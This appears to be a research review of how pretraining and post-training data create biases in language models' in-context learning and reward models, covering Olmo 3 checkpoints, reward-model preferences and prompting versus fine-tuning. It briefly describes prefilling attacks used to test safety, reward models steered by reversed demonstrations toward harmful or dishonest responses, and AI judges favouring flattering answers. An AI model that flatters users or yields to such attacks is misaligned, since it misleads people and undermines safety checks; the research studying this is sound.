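Wen and colleagues then tested their explanation by changing the data. They continued pretraining one intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B separately on three subsets of the original corpus. One subset was random, one came from data that in the original run had made the model more inclined to continue the series of answers, and one came from data that had made it more inclined to do the sums. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on the random subset, but with each selected subset it settled on the behaviour that subset was chosen to encourage.

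This is the study's best evidence that pretraining data can cause an in-context bias, but it comes from a small, preliminary experiment on one checkpoint and one arithmetic test. The researchers chose the data based on its earlier effect, so the result doesn't identify which documents mattered or why. The tests agree only weakly with each other, so data that makes the model do sums might not affect its answers on flipped labels.

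Yang and colleagues, whose synthetic documents stopped SmolLM2 from copying, found that kind of separation. They had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises that define a label or term and ask a question answerable only from the definition. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and trained a control on the original documents. When prompts swapped the names of the classes, as flipped-label tests do, training on the exercises improved accuracy on all three datasets. With made-up class names, the gains over the control were 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points. But the model's preference for copying word endings did not change.

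The wording of the training text mattered as well as its content. The synthetic documents changed SmolLM2's tendency to copy, but a billion tokens of natural passages that define a term and later use it did not. Someone searching a corpus for the source of a bias could easily pick documents that are on the right subject but have no effect on it.

### Choosing a checkpoint to post-train

If a checkpoint's in-context biases survive later training, developers could use prompts that take little compute to choose which checkpoint to turn into an assistant. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, one taken at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one taken at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They gave both the same post-training.

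After supervised training on mathematics, the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The other checkpoint scored 29.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers also tested the models after general post-training that included 1,000 safety examples. They used prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The 4.5-trillion-token model resisted 53% of these attacks, and the other resisted 21%.

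These are large differences, especially in safety, but comparing two checkpoints can't show how well the tests predict outcomes. Even if the tests were useless, the checkpoint they favoured would do better on both of two unrelated outcomes a quarter of the time. The researchers also tried other checkpoints nearby, as well as the final ones from pretraining and from the stage after it, and the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint still did best. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the other checkpoints ranked in the order their scores predicted.

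Another possible explanation is that the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens had an advantage just because it was earlier. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that extended pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. A better test would rank perhaps 20 checkpoints, including early ones with low scores and late ones with high scores, before post-training them all.

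### How the pretraining distribution becomes a prior

Theorists usually model pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. In the Bayesian account of ICL, the frequency of each task in that mixture becomes the model's prior. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, calculate how much a rare task suffers. Let θ* be the task that generated the examples in a prompt, π(θ*) its prior density and T the number of examples. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, the expected distance between the tasks it considers likely and the true one is at most

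[(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T)] × log(1/π(θ*)) + a remainder of order (log T)/T,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1 that belongs to the measure of distance. The logarithm is 6.9 for a prior of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million. Ignoring the remainder, the rarer task needs twice as many examples for the same guarantee. Text in which "negative" means praise must be very rare, so this fits the finding that models need many demonstrations to flip sentiment labels. Azizian and Hasan tested their theory only on numerical tasks, however.

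They also found that a task distribution with heavier tails, meaning more unusual tasks, helped small transformers adapt to regression problems far from the typical ones. This advantage disappeared when the models had few different tasks to train on, because a heavy-tailed distribution takes more samples to learn.

The same training data can also lead to two different priors. Small models in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) learned either a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, or a generalising one, whose prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. Suppose a model trains on urns with 20%, 50% or 80% red balls and then sees 60 red balls in 100 draws from a new urn. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 50% urn, so it gives the next ball about a 50% chance of being red. A generalising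 predictor with a uniform prior over proportions gives it about 60%.

More variety in pretraining does not always help. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the error of a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from its prompt. One part of the error is

e_misalign = ⟨C_test, K⟩,

where C_test describes how the test tasks vary and K is a matrix that depends on the pretraining tasks. The brackets stand for an inner product, which is large when the test tasks vary in directions that pretraining covered poorly. Adding more pretraining tasks reduced the total error when the test tasks were similar to them, but could increase it when they weren't. The measure also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers trained on the same regression problem.

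A preference for simplicity may also be inherited. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), transformers trained on tasks of varying complexity picked the simplest hypothesis that could explain the examples. Wen and colleagues tested a related idea in Olmo 3, that checkpoints with simpler internal activity generalise better. Their complexity measures had average absolute correlations with performance of 0.35 to 0.56, but they had picked the best layer for each measure, and a random measure reached 0.4 when its layer was picked the same way. Some checkpoints that generalised well looked simple and others looked complex.

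### A bias can belong to one checkpoint

None of this theory predicts that a score would go from 81% to 0% and back between checkpoints. If the corpus alone determined the prior, neighbouring checkpoints trained on the same shuffled corpus should have nearly the same one. Yet a researcher who had only the 2.19-trillion-token checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B would conclude that pretraining had taught the model to continue a series of answers, which is the opposite of what the checkpoint before or after would suggest.

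Other models also changed direction during pretraining in Yang and colleagues' test of copying. In OLMo-2-13B, the word in the question overtook the nearest example early on as the main influence on the answer, then briefly fell behind. In the older OLMo-7B-0424, the balance between the two changed repeatedly. But some biases do last. In 11 of the 16 series of checkpoints they examined, the model never learned to combine the definitions reliably, and the question never became the main influence on the answer for long.

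Researchers need several neighbouring checkpoints to tell a lasting bias from a passing one, and most developers release only the final model. Probing that model can show what it inherited, but the same corpus might have produced a different bias if training had stopped 20 billion tokens earlier.

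## Which biases come from preference data and other post-training?

Two assistants built from the same pretrained checkpoint can still end up with different biases, because post-training adds data of its own. Preference data often reach the assistant through a reward model, which gives each response y to a request x a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

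A lead of 1 means that the first response should win 73% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the model it started as. In the ideal case this gives

π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where π is the probability a model gives to a response, β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same result without a separate reward model.

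A bias can enter through the judges' tastes or through the responses they see. If the longer response is also the more accurate one in most pairs, the records don't show which quality the judges preferred, just as the film and restaurant reviews don't separate sentiment from topic. The reward model may then generalise from the records in a way the judges would reject. It also starts as a language model, so it may carry over preferences from pretraining. The formula also preserves any bias in the model from which the assistant was trained. If that model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love" and the reward model scores the two words equally, the assistant will still answer "freedom" twice as often.

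### Changing one feature at a time

Long responses tend to differ from short ones in many other ways, so a reward model that scores long responses higher doesn't prove that it rewards length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had a language model rewrite each response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. They tested length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 requests for each feature. Three people judged each pair.

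Four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, scored the same pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, who slightly preferred less of these features.

The average covers very different cases. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people also liked structure, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. For sycophancy, the reward models picked the flattering version about as often as people did. Three assistants acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked it roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

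All four reward models learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, the structured response won 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. This seemingly small imbalance can partly explain the strong preference for jargon because the test records only which response scores higher, not by how much. A Bradley–Terry model that learned nothing except the jargon pattern would score jargon higher by log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, so it would prefer the response with jargon every time if two responses differed only in jargon.

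The margin matters when developers train an assistant. With β = 1, a lead of 0.18 multiplies the odds of the jargon version over the plain one by only 1.19. With β = 20, it multiplies them by about 34. The same reward model could therefore barely affect one assistant's style and ruin another's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed that preference data can weaken these biases. They added pairs in which the losing response had the unwanted feature and trained the reward models further. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it fell most for vagueness and jargon. It rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, where the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did. But reducing a bias with new data doesn't prove that the old data caused it, which would require training a reward model on Skywork without the imbalance.

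### What a reward model inherits

Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged over reward models built on different language models, which hides any bias that comes from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of bias.

Their method, exhaustive token search, works because a reward model can score any response. The researchers ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in the vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

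To test whether this held more generally, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary compiled by psychologists. It lists words for agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and words for communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored words from the dictionary as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

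The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

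The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", which is evidence against the possibility that the models score some words highly whatever the question. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, taken from a second dictionary, the two families differed in the same direction for the best thing and the worst thing, so those differences are much weaker evidence about values.

### Tracing the difference to the language models

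Christian and colleagues then asked the same questions of the language models themselves, using the log probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each word. The same pattern appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so the difference existed before any preference training.

They also searched the whole vocabulary for the largest differences between the two families. Turned around, the formula for π_new says that log(π_new/π_start) is the reward that would change one model into the other, up to a scale and a constant. The plain log ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, its log ratio is 6.9, while a word that goes from 0.1 to 0.6 gets only 1.8. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

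score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. The word that goes from 0.1 to 0.6 now scores 0.63 and the junk token almost nothing. (They chose this score partly because it recovered ten authority words that they had trained a copy of Gemma to favour.)

Of 85,517 tokens ranked in the direction from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

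### How much preference data does it take?

The ten reward models came from several developers, so their training differed in other ways. For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed until it stabilised about a third of the way through training, without closing.

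Using a different collection, they varied the number of preferences from 13,000 to 106,000. More data narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of it. The source of the data made little difference. But a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the Llama one at the largest amount. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, but that group used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases as well.

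This is good evidence that a bias seen after preference training may come from an earlier stage. But Gemma and Llama differ in more than their pretraining text, so it doesn't show that pretraining documents caused the bias, let alone which ones. The evidence is also mostly from one-word answers. Earlier searches over responses of a few tokens found similar patterns, but the researchers did not train assistants with these reward models and compare their conversations.

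An assistant can inherit the same bias twice if its reward model comes from the same family. Suppose the starting model favours "freedom" over "love" by 2 to 1, and the reward model built from it scores "freedom" 0.5 higher. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds by e^(2 × 0.5) = e, to about 5.4 to 1. Someone who probed only the finished assistant could easily attribute the whole preference to the judges, who may have had no preference between the two words.

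### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

A reward model can also fit its training data well while relying on a poor rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of the same data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. Its counterfactual memorisation is

P(correct choice | pair in training) − P(correct choice | pair left out).

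If reward models rank a pair of responses correctly with probability 0.95 after training on that pair and 0.30 otherwise, the difference is 0.65. In that case they must have memorised the pair, because their general rules favour the wrong response.

The researchers studied reward models built on Llama-3.2-1B, using two collections of human preferences. When the judge preferred the longer or more complex response, the reward models usually chose correctly even on pairs they had not seen. When the judge preferred the shorter one, they tended to be right only after training on that pair. Similarly, the reward models readily generalised a preference for responses that comply with the request, but memorised the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

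Accuracy on the training data hides the shortcut because the reward model has memorised many of the exceptions. The shortcut reappears when the reward model scores new responses, including those an assistant produces during its training.

Some of what the reward models learned had little to do with quality. In one collection of responses from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of how the reward models behaved. The reward models seem to have detected each model's style and scored its responses according to how good that model's responses usually are. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, not causal estimates. They predicted the reward models' successes from a long list of annotated features, and did not remove a feature from the data to see whether the behaviour changed. They also left out each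 pair only five times, which makes its estimate noisy.

### Do judges favour typical text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a bias that is harder to see in a response than one towards length or jargon. They call this typicality bias, report finding it in preference datasets, and argue that it is a central cause of mode collapse, in which post-trained models give much the same answer every time. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tended to choose the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when both were equally correct. If so, a reward model that reproduced human preferences perfectly would reproduce this bias too.

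The formula for π_new shows how it could narrow an assistant's answers. Suppose that, among equally good responses, the reward is α log π_start(y | x), so more typical text scores higher. Then

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x)^(1 + αβ).

If the starting model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and αβ = 1, their new probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most likely answer becomes even more likely, although nobody thought it was better.

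If this account is right and preference training teaches models to prefer typical text, they should favour such text more as judges after that training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO. Each version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

Post-training made the models' stories more predictable. Surprisal per token, measured with the other family's base model, fell by 7.0 to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. Almost all of the drop came with SFT, before any training on preferences, although DPO did make the stories more familiar to each family's own final model. But when the models were asked which of two stories was better, none showed an increase of even one percentage point in its estimated preference for the more predictable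 story after post-training. With only ten writing prompts, the data are still consistent with an increase of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. Story length and the order in which the two stories appeared had more influence on the models' choices after post-training.

This counts against a simple version of the typicality account, but not decisively. When a model is asked to judge stories, it may not pick the ones its DPO training implicitly rewards. A model could also write many different stories that are each easy to predict, so predictability does not rule out variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, while Nik Khah and Bahreini cite another in which much of the loss occurred during SFT. Which stage reduces diversity more may depend on the model and on how diversity is measured.

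A cliché can have a much more specific source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Accidental patterns in the example responses

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show that a model can also learn to treat accidental features of a dataset as cues for the behaviour. They mainly studied Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 whose developers released all its post-training data.

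One dataset taught Tülu 3 to correct false premises. It included about 250 questions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each with an answer denying the premise. Like the film and restaurant reviews, these examples are underspecified, because they fit both "deny false claims about inventions" and "deny any claim in this format". The two rules give different answers when the claim is true. When the researchers asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model denied that he had.

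They then retrained the model on changed data. It rejected true claims less often when the data had fewer of the false-premise examples, or when it had added examples that accepted true claims. They also removed the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the answers to two-part mathematics problems, where it had appeared 93% of the time. The retrained model never used the phrase, which rules out pretraining as its source. Retraining on changed data gives much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between the data and the behaviour.

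The cue need not have any sensible connection to the response. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. Older commercial models have similar quirks. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer, but nobody outside Anthropic can trace that to particular training examples.

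Murray and colleagues followed several of these habits from SFT through DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The habits generally persisted, though some grew stronger and others weaker in ways the researchers could not predict.

Examples in the prompt had a larger effect. The researchers placed question-and-answer examples before the true claims about inventions. Examples that accepted true claims reduced the false denials. Examples of denials led to more false denials than the accepting examples did, but far fewer than a prompt with no examples. Even unrelated examples suppressed the habit. Murray and colleagues suggest that Tülu 3 had learned this habit for short, standalone questions, and that any preceding text made the prompt less similar to that training data.

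Adding demonstrations can hide a post-training bias, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them to measure it. Random demonstrations also counteracted Llama 3 8B's trained reliance on length, but those supplied evidence against the length rule. Here, even examples of the habit itself lowered its rate.

### Reward models that learn from demonstrations

Ordinary reward models are not trained to use demonstrations. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) built one that is. Its prompt contains up to 64 demonstrations (each a request, a preferred response and a rejected one), followed by a new response to score. They trained it to predict preferences on other response pairs from one to 16 demonstrations at a time.

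For each response, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence s. For two responses, labelled 1 and 2, the researchers combine these into

μ = σ(u₁ − u₂) and τ = softplus(s₁) + softplus(s₂) + 1,

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s). The estimate of how probable it is that the first response wins is then a beta distribution with mean μ, and a larger τ makes it narrower.

On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. When Hong and colleagues reversed the preferences in the demonstrations to favor harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed them on up to 89% of new pairs.

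When two ordinary reward models were given the same kind of demonstrations, their accuracy on RM-Bench fell. One dropped from 70.2% with no demonstrations to 67.8% with 64, and the other from 68.2% to 64.9%. The demonstrations illustrated preferences that the models had largely learned already, so the models had less to gain from them. Testing how far demonstrations could change the models' preferences would require demonstrations with those preferences reversed.

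To measure an ordinary reward model's bias, it makes more sense to alter the responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, than to add demonstrations. An experimenter could test an in-context reward model with ambiguous demonstrations. In half the prompts, every preferred response would be both longer and more accurate than the rejected one, and in the other half it would be both shorter and less accurate. The model would then choose between two new responses, one short and accurate, the other long and inaccurate. If it relied on length, it would choose the long response in the first half and the short one in the second.

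Hong and colleagues did not run such a test. If they had, low confidence after one demonstration would partly reflect the uniform prior they chose for training rather than anything inherited. Their training procedure pulls the model towards that prior, and pulls hardest when there are few demonstrations. For the version they used most, the training loss is lowest when μ is 0.917 with one demonstration and 0.994 with 16.

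The model also tends to match the proportions in its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preference in some fraction of the demonstrations, the model followed the reversed preference on a similar fraction of new pairs. With 64 demonstrations, the two fractions differed by 0.076 on average. A Bayesian learner that assumed one consistent judge with occasional lapses would side with the majority almost every time. Matching is useful for representing a divided public, but because of it, counting the demonstrations needed to flip a preference would mostly measure how this model was trained to interpret demonstrations.

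### How much of the evidence uses demonstrations?

Very little of the evidence on biases from post-training comes from in-context learning. Bharadwaj and colleagues, Christian and colleagues, Verhoeven and colleagues, and Nik Khah and Bahreini all measured biases from scores, probabilities or choices, with no demonstrations in the prompt. Murray and colleagues identified model habits the same way and added examples only to test whether the habits would persist. Hong and colleagues used demonstrations throughout, but to steer a reward model rather than to find out what it had inherited.

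The experiments that used demonstrations to study post-training tested either instruction tuning, in GPT-3 and PaLM, or training on numerical functions, in Qwen3. None of them isolates the effect of preference data.

No published study appears to have changed only the preference data and then measured the effect with underspecified demonstrations. Researchers could do this by training two copies of an open SFT model with DPO on the same requests. The longer response would usually win in the first copy's preference pairs, and length would make no difference in the second's. They would then give both copies and the original SFT model the ambiguous test of length against accuracy. They would also need to collect ordinary responses without demonstrations. If the first copy wrote longer responses but all three models behaved alike on the ambiguous test, the test would have missed a bias that the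 preference data had caused.

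## Does a model generalise the same way from a prompt as from fine-tuning?

An in-context score is a good guide to what training does only if a model generalises the same way from examples in its prompt as from examples it is trained on. Several groups have compared prompting and training on the same examples, and at first sight their results conflict.

### Rules or resemblance

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a puzzle in which every item has two features, the first being A or B and the second X or W. The learner sees that AX and AW are stars and that BW is a circle, and then has to label BX. The simplest rule is that the first feature determines the label, so a learner that follows it answers "circle". A learner that relies on similarity gives each label half the time, because BX is as similar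 to AX as it is to BW.

Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial items followed the rule when the labels were stored in their weights, but relied entirely on resemblance when the labels were in the prompt. The networks in the prompt test had first learned to use examples through training that rewarded neither strategy, so relying on resemblance seems to be a tendency of in-context learning itself.

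Pretraining on language seems to change how a model generalises from a prompt. A 70-billion-parameter language model tended to follow the rule when the items were in its prompt, while a 1-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on resemblance. Chan and colleagues suspected that language contains many rules of this sort and that only large models learn them. To support this, they trained a small network on sequences that required the rule, and it then applied the rule in context to new sequences. They did not test how the large model would generalise from information learned in its weights, because that would have required controlling its training data and retraining it.

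### The same number pairs, learned two ways

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares how a pretrained language model generalises from a prompt and from fine-tuning. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which can be drawn as a point on a grid. The researchers divide the grid with a straight line at an angle they choose, then label pairs on one side "Baz" and pairs on the other "Rud". They picked these words because they mean nothing and are rare in training text.

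The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B. For each number of examples, up to 200 per label, they compared prompting the model with fine-tuning a fresh copy on the same examples in the same order. They tested all 10,000 possible pairs.

The prompted model and the fine-tuned copies had similar accuracy, which rose at a similar speed, but the fine-tuned copies were more confident. They also made different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model tended to reuse values it had seen. If (30, 62) was "Baz", it might also label other pairs "Baz" if they had 30 in first place or 62 in second. It also tended to divide the grid along its diagonal, as if the label depended on which number was larger.

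Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect that second bias. Suppose the true line crosses the centre of the grid at 30°. The pair (80, 70) lies above this line even though its second number is smaller. But only about 11% of all pairs fall between the line and the diagonal, so a model that only compared the two numbers would still score about 89%.

Confavreux and colleagues therefore varied the angle, with 20 sets of examples for each, and fitted a straight line to the model's answers. The prompted model's line was too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°. Both errors are towards 45°, where comparing the numbers gives the right answer. The prompted model was also most accurate at 0°, 45° and 90°, the angles that suit its two habits.

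The fine-tuned copies also did better at those three angles, but their bias towards the diagonal was weaker than with prompting. Fine-tuning started from the same pretrained model rather than from scratch.

Confavreux and colleagues found the same two habits when Qwen3-8B and two larger Gemma 3 models learned from prompts. The habits were weaker but still present when adjectives ranked from "abysmal" to "amazing" replaced the numbers. Since the comparison habit appears across model families, the researchers think it probably comes from pretraining. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining data. They also did not try every reasonable way of fine-tuning, so other settings might strengthen or remove the remaining bias.

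The methods also produced different activity inside the network. The researchers recorded this activity for each of the 10,000 pairs and measured how similar the patterns were. In the fine-tuned copies, the patterns had collapsed by the middle layers into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one per label. With a prompt, different pairs kept different patterns through all the layers. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the collapse but did not prevent it.

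This suggests one reason why the two kinds of learning could differ on a later task. If fine-tuning discards whatever doesn't help to separate "Baz" from "Rud", the model can't use that information to answer a question about something else. But Confavreux and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. They did not restore the lost information and check whether the fine-tuned copies then generalised as the prompted model did.

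### When the order of the labels becomes the rule

A larger difference appeared when the labels in the prompt strictly alternated. After "Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud" and so on, the model answered "Baz" for every pair of numbers it was then given, including pairs that the prompt had labelled "Rud". This happened in all ten sets of examples tested. Longer repeating patterns, such as one with a period of eight, had little or no effect.

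An experimenter who wants a balanced prompt might naturally alternate the labels. This unintentionally leaves the demonstrations underspecified, because "alternate the labels" fits them as well as the line does. Some Olmo 3 checkpoints followed a similar rule when they continued a series of answers instead of doing the sums. Ordinary fine-tuning on separate pairs doesn't allow such a rule, because each pair appears without the previous label next to it.

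Some researchers have argued that in-context learning is a hidden form of gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in fine-tuning. They showed that a transformer with suitable weights can imitate such adjustments while it reads a prompt. If real models worked this way, one might expect prompting and fine-tuning to produce similar biases.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, gave two reasons to doubt that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order has no effect, whereas in-context learning is known to be sensitive to order. The theoretical constructions behind the equivalence also need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and those in LLaMA 7B are far less sparse. The first argument is weaker against fine-tuning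 in practice, which uses small batches and so can also depend on order. Shen and colleagues compared small-batch methods with in-context learning, using eight demonstrations in ten different orders, and concluded that the equivalence remained unproven.

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), the order of examples in the prompt drastically changed the accuracy of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The prompts held examples of two simple tasks and of a task that combines them, and accuracy depended on whether the examples of the combined task came first, in the middle or last.

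Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced part of how in-context learning works in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which labelled sentences using up to 12 demonstrations. Some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) attach the class of each demonstration sentence to its label. Later heads compute the class of the new sentence, find the labels attached to that class and copy them. This process is a lookup, and the researchers found no step that resembled gradient descent.

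The copying heads favour demonstrations near the end of the prompt, while another group of heads makes the model less likely to predict whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao disabled 24 of these opposing heads in Qwen3-4B, the model preferred the most recent label. With the heads active, reordering the demonstrations made no difference on average, but it changed the odds between the labels by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the individual prompts. Averaging a bias measurement over shuffled orders should therefore remove much of the order effect, but using a single fixed order could be badly misleading.

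### Facts read forwards and backwards

The number pairs test how a model fills in a grid from scattered points. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead studied whether a model can use a fact in a form it has never seen. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts or put the texts in its prompt, then tested what it could infer.

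They replaced most of the words with invented ones so that pretraining couldn't supply the answers. There were four main sets of texts:

- 100 comparisons, each repeated in ten examples. After "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- 69 syllogisms. From "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", it should infer that all troff are yomp.
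- 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities, taken from earlier work. Some celebrities appear only with the name before the description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name.
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The categories have the structure of real ones, so that "gruds are abmes" stands for "dogs are mammals", but every noun, verb and adjective is made up.

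The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was widest for the celebrities. With all the texts in its prompt, the model chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, much worse than guessing among four names. Some other celebrities had appeared with the description first, so fine-tuning had trained the model to predict their names. It always chose one of those names, regardless of the description. It had learned which names tend to be answers, but not how to get from a description to a name when the texts gave the name first.

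In-context learning also did better on the simple comparisons, by a smaller margin, and on the syllogisms, by a larger one. Fine-tuning still beat chance on the syllogisms, perhaps because word association is enough to solve the easy forms. It also beat chance on reversals in the animal articles. If the texts say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can guess that eagles are birds without reversing anything.

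But putting the texts in the prompt hardly helped with categories about which they stated only one fact. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on some tests, including the syllogisms, with the texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. In-context performance on the celebrities also dropped when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense, so it depended partly on familiar material.

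Unlike the ambiguous reviews, the texts in these tests logically settle the answer, so a failure to reverse "A is B" is closer to a missing ability than to a preference between equally good rules. The preference for names the model has seen as answers is closer to a bias in the strict sense, though a harmful one.

### Adding the missing inferences

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning, the stronger method, to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to work out what followed from each document given all the others. They added these inferences to the training texts and fine-tuned again. The new model nearly matched in-context learning on the questions about celebrities and did better in many other cases.

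A later experiment suggests that fine-tuning had not taught the model to generalise as it does from a prompt. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts and added inferences for only one of them. The additions brought no measurable improvement on the other set. For reversals that could not be worked out any other way, the researchers suspect that the gain on the first set came from added sentences that matched the test questions exactly.

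Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length about facts stored in its weights, and the benefit did carry over to the second set. On pure reversals, the model generated candidate names and checked whether each one fitted the description. This worked far better than chance but far worse than having the facts in the prompt, because the model's checks were often wrong.

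Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer an equation that helps to locate the failure. For either method, the average number of bits saved in predicting the answer to a new question is

gain = information stored about the answer + correction of the model's prior − decoding loss.

The middle term is what a model gains just from learning what answers usually look like, and the last term, decoding loss, is what it loses by using its stored information badly. Generating names and checking them recovered some of the answers, so the weights must have held information that a direct question didn't bring out. Decoding loss therefore explains at least part of the fine-tuned model's poor performance.

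Other work suggests that models may store a fact in only one direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that do teach models to answer in both directions. They found little sign that the two directions share one stored representation, and their measurements were consistent with the model storing each direction separately. Adding reversed sentences to the training data may also work by making the model store the reverse direction separately.

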